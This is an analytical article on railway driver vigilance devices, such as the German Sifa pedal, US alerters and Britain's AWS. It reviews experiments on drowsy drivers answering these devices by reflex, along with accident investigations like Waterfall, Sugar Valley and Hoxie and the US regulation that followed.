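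Peter and colleagues concluded that the stress of monotonous work comes mainly from the repeated effort of becoming alert again, rather than from the monotony itself. Professional experience improved the timing of that effort but did not reduce the physical strain. If this is right, the Sifa is hard even on the drivers who appear to handle it best. On a long night run, a driver may be roused hundreds of times and drift back towards sleep after each.

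The drivers in the chamber may well have pressed the pedal without conscious thought. But their brain and heart recordings showed arousal during the press, which fits a learned awakening better than a press made while asleep.

### How far to trust the comparison

The drivers were not randomly assigned to trains or trucks, so the two groups could have differed in age, sleep habits or shift patterns as well as in their experience with the Sifa. Train drivers who could not cope with the device might also have left the railway before the study. A cleaner experiment would test the same people before and after several months of using the pedal.

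The numbers are also small. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, a split as uneven as nine against four would occur about one time in ten if both groups were equally prone to light sleep. The researchers also found significantly more frequent and more distinct drops in alertness among the train drivers, so the difference in drowsiness does not depend on that count alone. But only four truck drivers had any light sleep, and one unusual sleeper among four can shift a ratio considerably. Three errors against none is weak evidence by itself, especially if one person made more than one of them.

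The horn may explain part of the difference in drowsiness. It is loud enough to wake people, so drivers who keep it from sounding lose some help in staying awake. If so, the train drivers' skill was partly a cause of their sleepiness as well as a way of coping with it. The evidence that they had learned something would be just as strong, but what they had learned would look worse.

The setting limits the results most. Almost anyone will get drowsy in a dark, silent room with their eyes shut, so the experiments don't show how often drivers reach this state at work. A real cab is noisy and moving, and drivers have signals to watch and brakes to work. The experiments do show that a person can drift in and out of light sleep and still satisfy a Sifa. This is enough to establish that a punctual release doesn't prove sustained wakefulness, but estimating the risk on an actual line would take more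 evidence.

### Drowsy operators in other laboratories

One group ran all of the Sifa experiments, and several of the same people were involved from 1977 to 1990. No other laboratory seems to have repeated the comparison between trained and untrained operators.

In a closely related study in Paris, *Human operator efficiency in monotonous transport operations*, Coblentz, Cabon and Ignazi (1989) set out to establish how a driver's use of a dead man's pedal relates to vigilance. They gave participants a monotonous simulated train-driving task, which the Marburg experiment lacked. They recorded the EEG and also measured the physical effort on the pedal. Measuring effort is useful because two presses can both satisfy a device yet differ in force, and a driver might press more weakly or more heavily before starting to respond late. The design answers one of the main objections to the Marburg work,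 but it does not by itself make the study a replication.

In a US study, *Engineman Stress and Fatigue*, Kuehn (1992) put four certified engineers in a locomotive simulator to test whether shorter rest made them perform worse. Each engineer worked a 12-hour day followed by an 8-hour day, once with 12 hours off in between and once with 8. They drove a simulated 117-car freight train in runs of an hour and a half to two hours, with an observer in the cab and an alerter switched on.

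The observers saw engineers doze off while the train was running, and the engineers admitted it in interviews afterwards. The engineers also broke speed limits and failed to sound the horn at crossings. Shortening the rest periods made no clear difference. Kuehn suspected that even the short rest periods, which were quiet and supervised, were better than the rest the engineers usually got at home.

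This supports Marburg in a general way. The engineers nodded off even though they had a train to drive and were supposed to keep their eyes open, with an alerter running and somebody sitting beside them. The study provides little evidence of how they responded to the alerter, because it compared work schedules and wasn't designed to test the device. The driving errors also don't show how dozing affected performance. Runs in which observers noted dozing didn't have the most errors, but an error count over nearly two hours is a crude measure of the effect of a nap that lasts seconds. Kuehn thought a measure with finer timing might find an effect.

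### The American study that saw no habituation

The most recent American experiment, *Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs* (Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues, 2024), appears at first to contradict these findings. A team working for the Federal Railroad Administration looked for habituation to alerts in a simulator and reported that they had not observed it. Nine engineers drove a simulated freight route for 4 to 6 hours each. The researchers treated the first engineer's run as a trial and analysed the other eight.

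Their method relied on a standard feature of habituation, which is that an unfamiliar sound should restore a person's faded response to a repeated sound for a while. The researchers played two tones that do not occur in a locomotive cab, at varying intervals along the route, and asked the engineers to press a call button when they heard one. They compared the last response time to the alerter before each tone with the first one after it. An engineer who had habituated to the alerter should have responded slowly before the tone and more quickly after it.

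The engineers pressed the alerter's button 288 times, always before it triggered a penalty brake. They took 3.52 seconds on average to respond just before an unfamiliar tone and 3.75 seconds just after one. This small difference was the opposite of what habituation would predict and was not statistically significant.

Ozdemir and colleagues gave several reasons why they might have missed an effect. A computer sounded 10 to 13 times per engineer to remind the experimenters to play the dispatcher. Engineers heard it over the radio and many answered it, so the researchers had to count it as another unfamiliar tone. These interruptions may have left too little quiet time for habituation to build up. The engineers also did not know the route, and strangers were watching them. Five of the nine reported no fatigue, and two of those five felt more attentive than on a normal day.

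The response times raise another doubt. The alerter in this simulator showed a silent countdown on the screen for 5 seconds before sounding an alarm. The researchers timed each response from "the start of the alerter". If that means the start of the countdown, as their description suggests, the average press came before there was any sound to habituate to. It would also mean the engineers were watching their displays closely, which fits their reports of feeling alert.

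Even if this experiment had been flawless, it would not have tested the Marburg claim, because it looked for slower responses, and the Marburg drivers kept responding on time as their vigilance fell. Distinguishing such drivers from attentive ones requires an independent measure of drowsiness, such as an EEG, and the American study included no such measure.

The choice of participants is also a problem. These engineers had driven trains for 17.5 years on average, and the least experienced for nine, so any effect of practice on how they answered an alerter had set in long before the experiment. Comparing their first hour with their fifth could reveal a change within the day, but detecting a change that takes months or years would require a comparison with novices, such as the truck drivers in Marburg.

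One result of the study is relevant here, although its designers were not looking for it. In the same sessions in which they answered every alerter, the engineers missed 9 of the 68 unfamiliar tones that the researchers had planned, about 13 per cent. Video showed that they were nearly always busy with something else, such as sounding the horn or taking down instructions. The comparison is not quite fair, because missing a tone had no consequence, whereas ignoring the alerter would have stopped the train. Still, the engineers' perfect record with the alerter did not mean that they responded to every new signal, even though they were wide awake.

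### Tired drivers of automated trains

Automation takes away most of the driver's normal control movements, so the periodic response is one of the few things the driver still does. In 2025, Bosch, Hoyer and colleagues tested 14 professional drivers at the German Aerospace Center in a simulator where the train drove itself (*Multi-Sensor Vigilance Detection in Train Drivers*). The drivers only had to operate the dead man's handle and sound the horn when they saw an object on the track.

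Each driver made three such journeys. During the second, they also spent 55 minutes on an n-back task, in which a person follows a series of items and says whether each one matches the item a set number of steps earlier. The researchers used this tiring task to imitate the mental fatigue of a long shift, then compared the third journey with the first.

The drivers missed more of the handle's reminders when they were tired. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.25), but Bosch and colleagues described the effect as large (rank-biserial correlation = 0.637). With so few drivers, a real effect could easily fail to reach significance, so a large estimate would be a reason to run a bigger study.

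But the estimate is probably too high. On this scale, a measure should score about 0 if the drivers' increases and decreases cancel out, and 1 if every driver changes in the same direction. One of the brain rhythms in the study barely changed overall (p = 0.952), but its published effect size is 0.514. All eight published effect sizes fit a formula that gives 0.5 when there is no overall change. Recalculated from the published test statistic, the effect size for missed reminders should be between about 0.3 and 0.5, depending on how many drivers showed any change. The effect is therefore moderate at best, and the sample is too small to rule out chance.

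If a larger study confirmed this result, it would not really conflict with the Marburg findings. These drivers were tired from mental work, whereas the Marburg drivers were drifting in and out of sleep in the dark, and missing a reminder is a much smaller failure than missing a deadline that stops the train. The Marburg drivers also sometimes let the horn sound. A railway might therefore benefit from recording how often each driver waits for a warning, instead of looking only at emergency stops. The 1990 comparison suggests that such a record would be misleading for the most practised drivers, who triggered the fewest warnings relative to their episodes of light sleep.

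## Field observation: what drivers do and say in service

Before the Marburg researchers settled on their dark chamber, they interviewed about 50 working train drivers, rode in cabs and recorded how drivers worked the Sifa on normal shifts. Drivers said they were often drowsy on long night runs, yet the Sifa hardly ever stopped a train because its driver had failed to release the pedal.

### What German drivers told the interviewers

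The drivers ranked the effects of shift work as their main source of stress, with monotony close behind. Peter and colleagues reported that all of them found driving priority trains at night particularly strenuous, such as long-distance freight trains, which run at a constant high speed for hours. They said deep sleep was rare on these runs but drowsiness was fairly common.

Some described a driver who was snoring, with eyes closed and head dropped, but who still released the pedal unprompted a few times before the horn first sounded. If "a few" means three or four releases at intervals of 10 to 20 seconds, followed by half a minute of silence until the horn, the spell lasts only one to two minutes. At 160 km/h the train covers roughly 3 to 5 kilometres in that time, easily far enough to pass a signal.

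Peter and colleagues identified these sleepers only as "the driver" and did not say how many people told such stories. People don't usually hear themselves snore, so the accounts presumably came from somebody else in the cab, and several could describe the same incident.

The interviews had no fixed list of questions, and the researchers pressed less hard when a driver seemed to regard the subject as a "professional taboo", so the drivers with the most to hide may have said the least. The interviews therefore can't show how common it was for drivers to answer the Sifa while apparently asleep, though some drivers knew of people who had done so. All the drivers said the pedal had become second nature within months, which is easier to trust because saying so didn't put their jobs at risk.

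The drivers also said that most emergency brakings happened during slow running and shunting, when other tasks made it hard to attend to the pedal. French tram operators later reported the same problem in busy streets. If the drivers were right, even the rare brakings mostly involved drivers who were awake and busy.

### A rhythm that continues regardless

Researchers observing from the cab saw that most drivers worked the pedal in a fairly steady rhythm. The interval varied between drivers, but most preferred 10 to 20 seconds, which is 180 to 360 releases an hour. About 103 would have been enough to prevent an emergency stop. Drivers seem to have found it easier to keep a beat than to wait for the lamp, and some said they preferred the pedal to the hand controls because they could keep a steadier rhythm with their foot.

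Drivers kept releasing the pedal rhythmically while they were concentrating on driving. This is good evidence that the release had become automatic, since an action that needed attention should have become irregular when the driver's attention was elsewhere. Fruhstorfer and colleagues report that the rhythm also continued when vigilance was low, so a railway that looked only at the pedal record would have trouble telling a driver busy with a difficult approach from one who was nodding off.

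The pedalling was hard on the legs. Drivers occasionally used both feet at once and more often alternated them, which kept the body in an uncomfortable position. Older drivers complained of backache and leg pain after long journeys, and some blamed their varicose veins on years of Sifa operation. In the United States, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Human Factors Survey of Locomotive Cabs* (1972) had already described the dead man's pedal as unsatisfactory as a vigilance device and recommended using bodily functions other than muscular work.

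A stranger in the cab gives the driver company and a reason to stay awake, so observers on ride-alongs probably see less dozing than there is on an ordinary night. Company does not always keep drivers awake, though, since American engineers dozed beside an observer in Kuehn's simulator. The rhythm is less likely to result from being watched, because the researchers also recorded Sifa operation over long periods of normal work.

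### What the warnings revealed in bulk

A 1972 report to the West German transport minister drew on a very large sample of drivers. According to Peter and colleagues, it found that horn warnings were not very frequent and forced brakings were extremely rare. Hildebrandt, Rohmert and Rutenfranz, who co-wrote the report, published a paper in 1973 on how drivers' triggering of safety devices varied over the year, and another in 1974 on 12-hour and 24-hour rhythms in drivers' errors and the influence of tiredness.

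Human sleepiness roughly follows a 12-hour rhythm on top of a 24-hour one, which can produce a strong peak in the small hours and a weaker one in the early afternoon. If drivers' errors follow the same curve, the safety devices' records contain some evidence of tiredness, even though a single release is almost no evidence of it.

This is possible because small changes in many drivers add up. Suppose, for illustration, that warnings come at random and that a rested driver lets the horn sound once every ten hours on average and a tired one once every five. Over an eight-hour shift, the rested driver averages 0.8 warnings and the tired one 1.6, and their chances of exactly one warning are similar, at 36 and 32 per cent. A supervisor who sees one warning in a shift therefore learns almost nothing about whether that driver is tired. But 1,000 rested drivers would produce about 100 warnings in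 an hour and 1,000 tired ones about 200. Chance alone would usually move these totals by only 10 or 15, so the difference would be clear.

Railway traffic also peaks twice a day, in the morning and evening rush hours, so researchers have to divide these error counts by the number of drivers at work and check that the error peaks fall at the hours when people are sleepy. The kind of work changes with the hour too. If shunting causes most of the forced brakings, a railway that shunts mainly at night will record more of them at night even if its drivers are wide awake.

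Even then, warning counts can only show that drivers are sleepier at one hour than at another. They will probably understate how sleepy experienced drivers are at any hour, as the laboratory comparison with truck drivers suggested.

### Brain recordings from working drivers

Torsvall and Åkerstedt (1987) recorded the brain activity of train drivers at work, so they did not have to rely on what drivers were willing to admit. They described short bursts of alpha and theta waves interrupting the faster beta activity of people who were sleepy but still active.

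Alpha waves mean something different here than in Marburg, where people had their eyes closed. Open eyes normally suppress alpha waves, so when bursts appear in a driver watching the line, the driver is probably getting sleepy. Simon and colleagues (2011) later turned this idea into a measure, the percentage of alpha bursts, and used it on car drivers on real roads.

The recordings answer one of the main objections to the Marburg experiments by showing that drivers also get drowsy outside a silent chamber, with signals to watch and a train to run. But a burst in the EEG doesn't show what the driver's foot was doing at that moment, so the recordings support only half of the Marburg claim. They also can't establish how many accidents sleepiness causes. Peiris (2006) cited Torsvall and Åkerstedt for the view that reduced alertness lies behind many train accidents, especially at night, but presented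 it as a suggestion.

Train drivers' sleepiness can be studied in ordinary service. The Swedish study *Variation in sleepiness during early morning shifts* (Ingre, Kecklund and colleagues, 2004) followed 17 experienced drivers under normal working conditions.

### Cancelling a signal warning

Britain's Automatic Warning System (AWS) also requires an acknowledgement, but at signals instead of fixed intervals. The train passes over a magnet in the track as it approaches a signal. If the signal is green, a bell rings and the driver doesn't have to do anything. If it is yellow or red, a horn sounds, and the driver must press a button within 2.5 seconds or the brakes come on. After the driver presses the button, a disc in the cab, known as the sunflower, turns yellow and black as a reminder.

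*Literature Review on Cognitive Impacts of In Cab Warning Systems* (Ahmadi Rad, Hendry and Lefsrud, 2021), a report for the Canadian transport ministry, reproduces a British analysis of what the driver has to do in each case.

| Ahead of the train | Sound | Button | What the driver must then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green signal | Bell | None | Carry on |
| Double yellow signal | Horn | Cancel | Expect a single yellow next, and brake or coast |
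| Single yellow signal | Horn | Cancel | Expect a red next, and begin braking |
| Red signal | Horn | Cancel | Stop at the signal |
| Speed restriction | Horn | Cancel | Work out what the warning is for |

Four different situations produce the same horn and require the same press. A driver who passes a series of yellow signals is right to press at each one, and is still right to press at the red. The driver makes a mistake only by then failing to brake.

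An unthinking press is also more dangerous with the AWS than with the Sifa. If a Sifa driver fails to respond, the brakes usually stop a train that could have continued safely on a clear line. The AWS brakes only when there is something ahead that the driver should know about, and the press cancels that protection.

In a questionnaire survey of 277 British drivers by McLeod and colleagues (2005), 56 per cent said they had acknowledged such a warning automatically at least once in their careers, but only 2 per cent said they did it daily. The reasons drivers gave included the number of warnings and the fact that many were for things less important than a signal, such as temporary speed restrictions.

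Neither percentage gives a usable rate of automatic presses. Drivers hear the horn many times a day, so even someone who rarely responds automatically could easily have done it once in a career. But drivers can report only the automatic presses they noticed, and an action performed without attention is easy to miss and forget, so the true frequency could be well above what they remember.

McLeod and colleagues also examined data from on-train recorders, which do not depend on memory. Some drivers had begun to press the button before the horn sounded, or pressed it very soon afterwards. A later British study interpreted this as unconscious cancelling, which it may well be in some cases. But drivers know from experience where the magnets are and can usually see them in advance, so a driver who has already read the yellow signal ahead could also press early. The recorder data would look the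 same in both cases.

Other evidence suggests that drivers do not always cancel the AWS by reflex. Crick and colleagues (2004) found that more experienced drivers took considerably longer to respond to it, possibly because they had learned to read the signal before pressing. If practice simply turned the press into a reflex, they should have been faster. Merat and colleagues (2002) found that the AWS made drivers look at signals more, and that many of their first looks came after the warning had sounded, so for those drivers the warning worked as intended. Many drivers therefore seem to cancel the AWS reflexively some of the time, but this does not seem to be the normal response.

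A driver can read a yellow signal, consciously acknowledge the warning and still forget what the signal showed before it is time to brake. In a focus group of British drivers, 77.1 per cent said that they had at least occasionally forgotten the signal after acknowledging the warning, and 61 per cent were occasionally confused about what had set it off, though percentages from a focus group are rough. Ahmadi Rad and colleagues also cite a 1983 finding that a driver may be uncertain what an active warning refers to after about 7 seconds.

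### The Italian alarm that was often out of date

Italian drivers also passed stop signals after acknowledging an alarm about them, and in this case the investigators could explain how the habit had formed. The in-cab system predicted what the next signal would show and sounded the same alarm, acknowledged with the same button, for either a stop signal or an approach (caution) signal. The signal often cleared before the train reached it. Experienced drivers learned to be ready to press the button whenever they entered a new section of track, and they acknowledged the alarm without checking the display to see which signal it predicted.

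Two easily confused processes seem to have worked together. The information in the alarm was so often out of date that drivers stopped looking at it, which resembles habituation in the strict sense. They still had to press to acknowledge the alarm, so they kept doing it, and with practice the press became automatic. The designers presumably thought of the acknowledgement as proof that the driver had read the message, but drivers had come to use it to silence the alarm.

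In *A methodology for the analysis of SPAD*, Pasquini, Rizzo and Save (2004) combined incident databases with field investigation to study signals passed at danger (SPADs), in which a train passes a stop signal without permission. They found that drivers' real procedures were sometimes quite different from what the system's designers had assumed, and argued that investigators can easily miss such differences if they work only from records. Databases can show that a driver acknowledged an alarm, but investigators usually have to talk to drivers to find out what they use the button for.

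Making an alarm impossible to cancel would prevent reflexive cancelling, but drivers may then avoid using the device. New Zealand trains had a device to help drivers remember the last signal they had passed. Once activated, its alarm sounded for 6 seconds, and the driver could not switch it off. The country's Transport Accident Investigation Commission reported in *Recommendation 023/12* that few drivers used the device, both because of this uninterruptible alarm and because they easily confused the sound with other alarms in the cab.

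### How often does it happen?

This evidence does not show how often drivers answer a device without paying attention. Even the extent of fatigue among railway staff was still unclear when Fan and Smith (2018) reviewed the research in *A Preliminary Review of Fatigue Among Rail Staff*. They found 31 studies that had measured fatigue, with samples of 9 to 1,758 people, and more than half relied on subjective ratings alone. Most of the studies that looked at shifts found more fatigue at night, and one found that severe sleepiness was very common on both night and early morning shifts.

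Tired drivers can still pay attention. One study found that drivers could stay vigilant at the controls despite a considerable sleep debt. If a railway counted every tired driver who pressed a pedal as inattentive, it would greatly overestimate inattentive acknowledgement.

The literature can also look larger than it is, because later publications repeat earlier cases without adding new drivers. The Canadian review of 2021 repeats the Italian incidents from an American report of 2007, and readers who see them in both might take them for separate findings.

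A proper estimate would need a measure of drowsiness and the time of every acknowledgement from the same drivers, over enough ordinary shifts to include monotonous ones. Ozdemir and colleagues, whose simulator study found no habituation, recommended further observation aboard locomotives in service. Observers alone would not be enough, because they cannot always tell an attentive driver from one who is pressing out of habit. Recordings like Torsvall and Åkerstedt's, matched to a log of pedal releases, would come much closer to providing the data needed.

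## What accident investigations found and what regulators did

After a collision, investigators can often use data recorders, signal logs and tests on similar equipment to reconstruct what the driver did with the controls in the last few minutes. But they do this only when something has gone badly wrong. If a vigilance device stops a train because its driver has fainted, the train is usually delayed, the driver gets medical care, and hardly anyone publishes a report. Nobody investigates when a drowsy driver answers every warning and happens to meet only green signals. A device could stop 99 trains with unconscious drivers and fail on the hundredth, and the published investigations might describe only the failure. Accident reports can show that a device can fail in a particular way, but not how often it does so or how many collisions it has prevented.

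The main cases differ in what kept the device from applying the brakes. At Waterfall in Australia, it was probably the weight of an unconscious driver's legs. In the United States, it may have been a sleeping engineer's hand at Sugar Valley, and it was probably the train's automatic horn at Hoxie.

### Waterfall: a pedal that a leg could hold

On 31 January 2003 a four-car passenger train left Waterfall, south of Sydney, accelerated at full power and overturned at about 117 km/h on a curve with a limit of 60 km/h. The driver and six of the 47 passengers died. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation*, a medical condition had very probably incapacitated the driver shortly after the train left the station. The railway had not yet put the train's two data loggers into use, so investigators worked out its speed from signal logs and simulations.

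The train, a Tangara, had both a dead man's pedal and a dead man's handle, and the driver could use either. The pedal had to stay in a middle position, so in principle a slumped driver would push it too far and trigger the emergency brake. But holding the pedal in position took much less force than setting it. On the wrecked train and five others, setting it took 84 to 96 newtons, roughly the weight of 9 or 10 kilograms, and it did not release until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons. A driver could set the pedal with a deliberate push, then relax and hold it there with the weight of the leg alone.

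The railway had known about this for 14 years. In November 1988, the year the Tangara entered service, an instructor warned the project manager that the weight of a driver's legs, or feet jammed under the cab heater, would hold the pedal. The manufacturer first replied that it couldn't reproduce the problem. In 1991 it accepted that this was theoretically possible, but only for a driver heavier than 115 kg. The driver at Waterfall weighed about 118 kg. Letters and risk assessments about the pedal had accumulated before the accident, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had made it safer.

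After the accident, three police officers of the driver's height and weight pretended to be unconscious in a simulator. When both feet were forward, the weight of their legs alone held the pedal in position. One foot was enough if they crossed their legs and moved the seat back. Investigators then reproduced some of these results on a moving train. The volunteers could also keep the handle twisted while limp, but not reliably. These tests make the pedal the most likely explanation, although there is no recording of where the driver's feet were.

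Conscious drivers also defeated the pedal. Some drivers told investigators that colleagues wedged a signal flag between the desk and the pedal. All 29 cars in a random sample had wear marks that fitted a round wooden stick, and in eight of them somebody had added a gum-like substance to help the stick grip. Maintenance staff may have made some of the marks, but they seem unlikely to have made them all.

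The railway's other protection was the guard at the rear of the train, who could apply the emergency brake. But nobody had trained guards to recognise a speeding train, and some junior guards were reluctant to challenge a driver.

Several other types of train in the state also had a vigilance device, which a resting leg cannot satisfy, but the Tangaras did not. A study for the official inquiry concluded that the version on the intercity trains would have braked this train to a safe speed. It would have had little time to do so. The driver's last action was probably to apply full power, about 68 seconds before the train passed a signal further down the line, and only the more modern devices could wait, warn and brake within a minute. A train on another stretch of track might reach a dangerous speed sooner, so the NSW Ministry of Transport advised against treating a vigilance device as a full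 substitute for a working dead man's control.

### Sugar Valley: an alarm that a sleeping engineer may have answered

At about 3:13 a.m. on 9 August 1990, a Norfolk Southern freight train passed a stop signal near Sugar Valley, Georgia, and hit another train. Three crew members died, but the engineer who had passed the signal survived. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1991), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, attributed the collision to the engineer being "asleep, distracted, or inattentive".

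This locomotive had an alerter, and investigators found through testing that it would have begun a warning cycle as the train approached the signal. The alerter did not stop the train, so the engineer had presumably silenced it. The NTSB concluded that he "could have cancelled the alerter system while he was asleep" by reflex. The agency quoted this finding again in its *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter it wrote after a later collision.

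The sleep researcher Donald Tepas had explained that a sleeping person can tell sounds and lights apart and respond by reflex to a familiar one. On Norfolk Southern's alerters, a light flickered for about 10 seconds before the sound began, and the NTSB thought it was bright enough for a sleeper in a dark cab to see through closed eyelids. The engineer could therefore have reset the timer while asleep, before the alarm sounded.

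The evidence that the Sugar Valley engineer was asleep is circumstantial. The collision happened at an hour when people are especially likely to doze off. According to the NTSB, he had worked nights and slept by day for more than three weeks, then had just taken time off and slept at night for three nights. This makes sleep plausible, as do the Marburg recordings of people who released a pedal during light sleep, although those people woke slightly each time. But an engineer who was awake and thinking about something else could have pressed the same button, and the physical evidence would have been the same. The collision is reasonable evidence that an engineer can answer an alerter and still miss a stop signal, but weaker evidence that this engineer did so in his sleep.

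Two British accidents that investigators linked to microsleeps are less relevant to vigilance devices than they appear. In one of them, in August 2017, a train ran into the buffer stops at London King's Cross at about 4 mph. According to the trade magazine Rail Engineer, the driver had briefly closed her eyes because they were tired and stinging. Nine seconds passed between a short brake application and the emergency brake. A driver could have a lapse that short between two on-time releases of a Sifa pedal, and the device would not detect it.

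In the other accident, on 9 November 2016, a tram in Croydon, south London, entered a 20 km/h bend at 73 km/h and derailed, killing seven people and injuring 61. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch thought that the driver had probably lost awareness, perhaps in a microsleep, and then become confused about where he was. It recommended that the operator look into technology to monitor drivers' alertness and to brake a speeding tram automatically, neither of which was available at the time. Automatic braking works the same way whether the driver is asleep or disoriented.

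Two recent cases from New Zealand involve drivers who were certainly awake shortly before they made a mistake. In one, on 27 February 2024, a coal train passed a yellow signal on its way to meet another train at Cora Lynn. About two minutes later, its driver radioed to ask where the other train was and learned that it was waiting in the loop. Seventy-two seconds after the call, the driver passed a red signal at 44 km/h. The points happened to be set for the clear track, so the trains did not collide. The driver could not explain the mistake but was still suffering after-effects of COVID-19, according to the Transport Accident Investigation Commission's *Rail inquiry RO-2024-101* (2025). The driver's question about the other train was much better evidence of attention than pressing a pedal would have been, but it did not show that the driver would obey the next signal.

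The Transport Accident Investigation Commission's *Rail inquiry RO-2024-104* (2026) describes how the second driver passed two stop signals at Kereone in August 2024. The driver had checked the day's bulletin and a vehicle-tracking app, found no other traffic and expected a clear run. While using a mobile phone, the driver missed a radio conversation that gave a maintenance vehicle permission to travel towards the train, and later mistook caution and stop signals for proceed signals. A vigilance device could hardly have helped, because a driver using a phone can still press a button. The Commission pointed instead to existing engineering controls that protect against human error, which the railway had not fully adopted.

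### From Sugar Valley to the 2012 rule

After Sugar Valley, the NTSB asked the Federal Railroad Administration to "explore the parameters of an optimum alerter system". It also pressed for automatic train control, explaining that a computer would have detected that the train was not going to stop at the signal and triggered the locomotive's brakes. Unlike an alerter, automatic control checks the train's movement against the signal and does not depend on any sign from the engineer. Both agencies wanted automatic control but disagreed about whether better alerters were worth having in the meantime.

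At first the regulator pursued both. By June 1993 it had awarded two contracts for proposals to modify alerters so that operators could not reset them by reflex, and it later approved money for a prototype. The contractor then withdrew because it thought the market was too small. In August 1997 the regulator told the NTSB that its own public commitment to automatic train separation had probably removed that market. It argued that this technology and a new project on fatigue addressed the causes of the Sugar Valley accident, and it declined to spend more of its "scarce resources" on the alerter.

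In November 1997 the NTSB closed the recommendation as "unacceptable action" because it did not expect automatic systems to become widespread enough in the foreseeable future to replace better alerters.

By then there had been another collision, near Delia, Kansas. At about 2:15 a.m. on 2 July 1997, a Union Pacific freight train that had taken more than nine minutes to travel through a siding ran past the stop signal at the end and into the side of a passing train. The engineer, who died, had probably fallen asleep, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1999). He had not dimmed his headlight for the oncoming train, as engineers normally do, or answered its crew's radio calls. He dimmed his lights when the other train sounded its horn, so he may have woken, but he did not brake.

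His locomotive had no alerter, and the NTSB concluded that one might have helped him stay awake. That is fair, since an alarm several minutes earlier would have given him more time to become alert. But his response to the horn also raises doubt. If the NTSB's reconstruction is right, a loud noise woke him and he performed a routine action that suited the situation, but he still did not realize that he had to stop. He might have pressed an alerter's button in the same state.

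In its next recommendation, in October 1999, the NTSB asked the regulator to require a "cognitive alerter system that cannot be reset by reflex action" on every locomotive used on lines without automatic train separation. The regulator replied in 2000 that it now required a dead man's control or an alerter on passenger trains that lacked such a system. The requirement did not cover freight trains or rule out devices that could be reset by reflex.

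Union Pacific, which had received a similar recommendation, replied that its alerters were already "cognitive", although "the level of cognition is not optimal", and that nobody sold anything more sophisticated. The NTSB accepted this as a reasonable alternative in 2001. In 2002 it also closed its recommendation to the regulator, after concluding that the kind of alerter it had in mind did not exist.

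This outcome was somewhat circular. A contractor had abandoned a prototype because nobody would buy it, and the NTSB then gave up on a regulation that could have created buyers because there was no product. Still, a regulator can hardly require thousands of locomotives to carry a device that nobody has shown to work. It might have done better to pay for the prototype itself.

### Would an ordinary alerter have been enough?

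On 10 July 2005, two Canadian National freight trains collided head-on at Anding, Mississippi, at about 4:15 a.m., killing all four crew members. The northbound train had passed a stop signal at about 45 mph, and its crew had slept only about five and a half hours a day for at least three days. The northbound locomotive, like the one at Delia, had no alerter.

The NTSB now argued that even an ordinary alerter might have prevented the collision. It would have sounded four or five times in the four minutes after the train passed the first warning signal. The agency thought it unlikely that the engineer could have reset it that often by reflex "without any increase in his awareness". It contrasted this with Sugar Valley, where the train had slowed and entered a siding, so the alerter would have sounded less often.

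The Marburg experiments only partly support this argument, because the alertness that came with each release often faded within seconds. An alerter's alarm may rouse people more thoroughly than a release they make in their own rhythm, and at Anding it could also have woken the conductor. Still, the NTSB had no direct evidence that brief alertness would make an engineer look up and read a signal.

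It recommended alerters on the leading locomotives of all trains on lines without positive train control, a system that brakes a train when its crew fail to obey a signal. It no longer insisted on alerters that operators could not reset by reflex.

In 2006 the Federal Railroad Administration gave the wider revision of its locomotive rules to a working group, which met twelve times by April 2009 and reached only partial agreement on alerters. The agency settled the remaining points itself and published the rule in April 2012. In one respect the rule went further than the NTSB had asked after Anding, by requiring an alerter above 25 mph even on lines with positive train control. But it did not require a cognitive alerter, so an engineer can still reset the timer by pressing a button, as the NTSB believed a sleeping man could have done at Sugar Valley.

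The regulator nevertheless said that the rule addressed each of the NTSB's recommendations, including the one from 1999, which it quoted in full. This is hard to accept, because the rule met only part of that recommendation. It put alerters on freight locomotives, but not alerters designed to keep operators from acknowledging them by reflex. The regulator said it had incorporated existing railway practice and locomotive design, and that railroads were free to do more than the minimum.

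The regulator's economic estimates suggest why it might not have wanted to demand more. It expected the alerter requirement to cost about $4.5 million over 20 years and save about $2.3 million in accidents, both discounted to present values. The cost was nearly twice the savings, presumably because most freight locomotives already had alerters and the rule changed little for them. The rule as a whole was expected to save much more than it cost, but almost entirely through less frequent inspections of modern locomotives. A new kind of alerter would have required replacements or modifications across much of the fleet, and the regulator would have needed good evidence that it prevented many more collisions.

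### Hoxie: an alerter that the horn kept resetting

At 2:28 a.m. on 17 August 2014, two Union Pacific freight trains collided head-on at Hoxie, Arkansas. Both crew members on the southbound train died, and both on the northbound train were seriously injured. The southbound train had passed two signals requiring it to prepare to stop, and then a red signal.

Its locomotive had a horn sequencer, which saves the engineer from sounding the long-long-short-long signal for road crossings by hand. The engineer presses a switch once, often with a foot, and the horn repeats the pattern until the engineer turns it off. The collision destroyed the lead locomotive's recorder, but a recorder and a camera on the second locomotive allowed investigators to reconstruct the last five minutes. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015) gives this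 sequence:

- 4 minutes 53 seconds before impact, the engineer started the horn sequencer.
- It ran for just over 4 minutes. In that time the engineer changed the throttle once, but did nothing after passing the last signal before the red one.
- About three quarters of a minute before impact, after a road crossing, the engineer turned the sequencer off.
- The train hit the other one at 45 mph.

Tests on another locomotive of the same series showed that every blast of the horn reset the alerter, including those the sequencer produced automatically after the engineer's first. The horn therefore probably kept the alerter quiet for about four minutes without further action by the crew. When the sequencer stopped, the timer began a new interval of 53 seconds, the same length the 2012 formula gives for 45 mph, and the trains collided before it ended.

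The regulator calculated that the alerter could have sounded in two intervals without these resets. The NTSB's figure was at least three warnings, according to the Associated Press' *Automatic horn may be behind fatal Arkansas train crash*. Nobody can say whether the crew would have responded in time. The regulator also couldn't rule out that the engineer had been resetting the alerter by hand, because the record of button presses was lost with the lead locomotive.

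A well-placed warning can come too late even when nothing interferes with the timer. In April 2011, a rear-end collision at Red Oak, Iowa, killed two people about seven seconds before the alerter was due to activate. The Federal Railroad Administration noted this when it revised the intervals for slow trains.

In February 2015, during the Hoxie investigation, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations to the regulator and three industry associations (*NTSB Issues Urgent Safety Recommendations to Ensure Alertness Devices Work as Intended*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2015). The NTSB asked the regulator to prohibit automated inputs from resetting an alerter and to warn railroads about the danger, according to slides by the NTSB's chairman published by VTTI, a transport research institute in Virginia. Christopher Hart, then acting chairman, told Progressive Railroading and other media that alerters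 had treated automated events "as if they had been human inputs".

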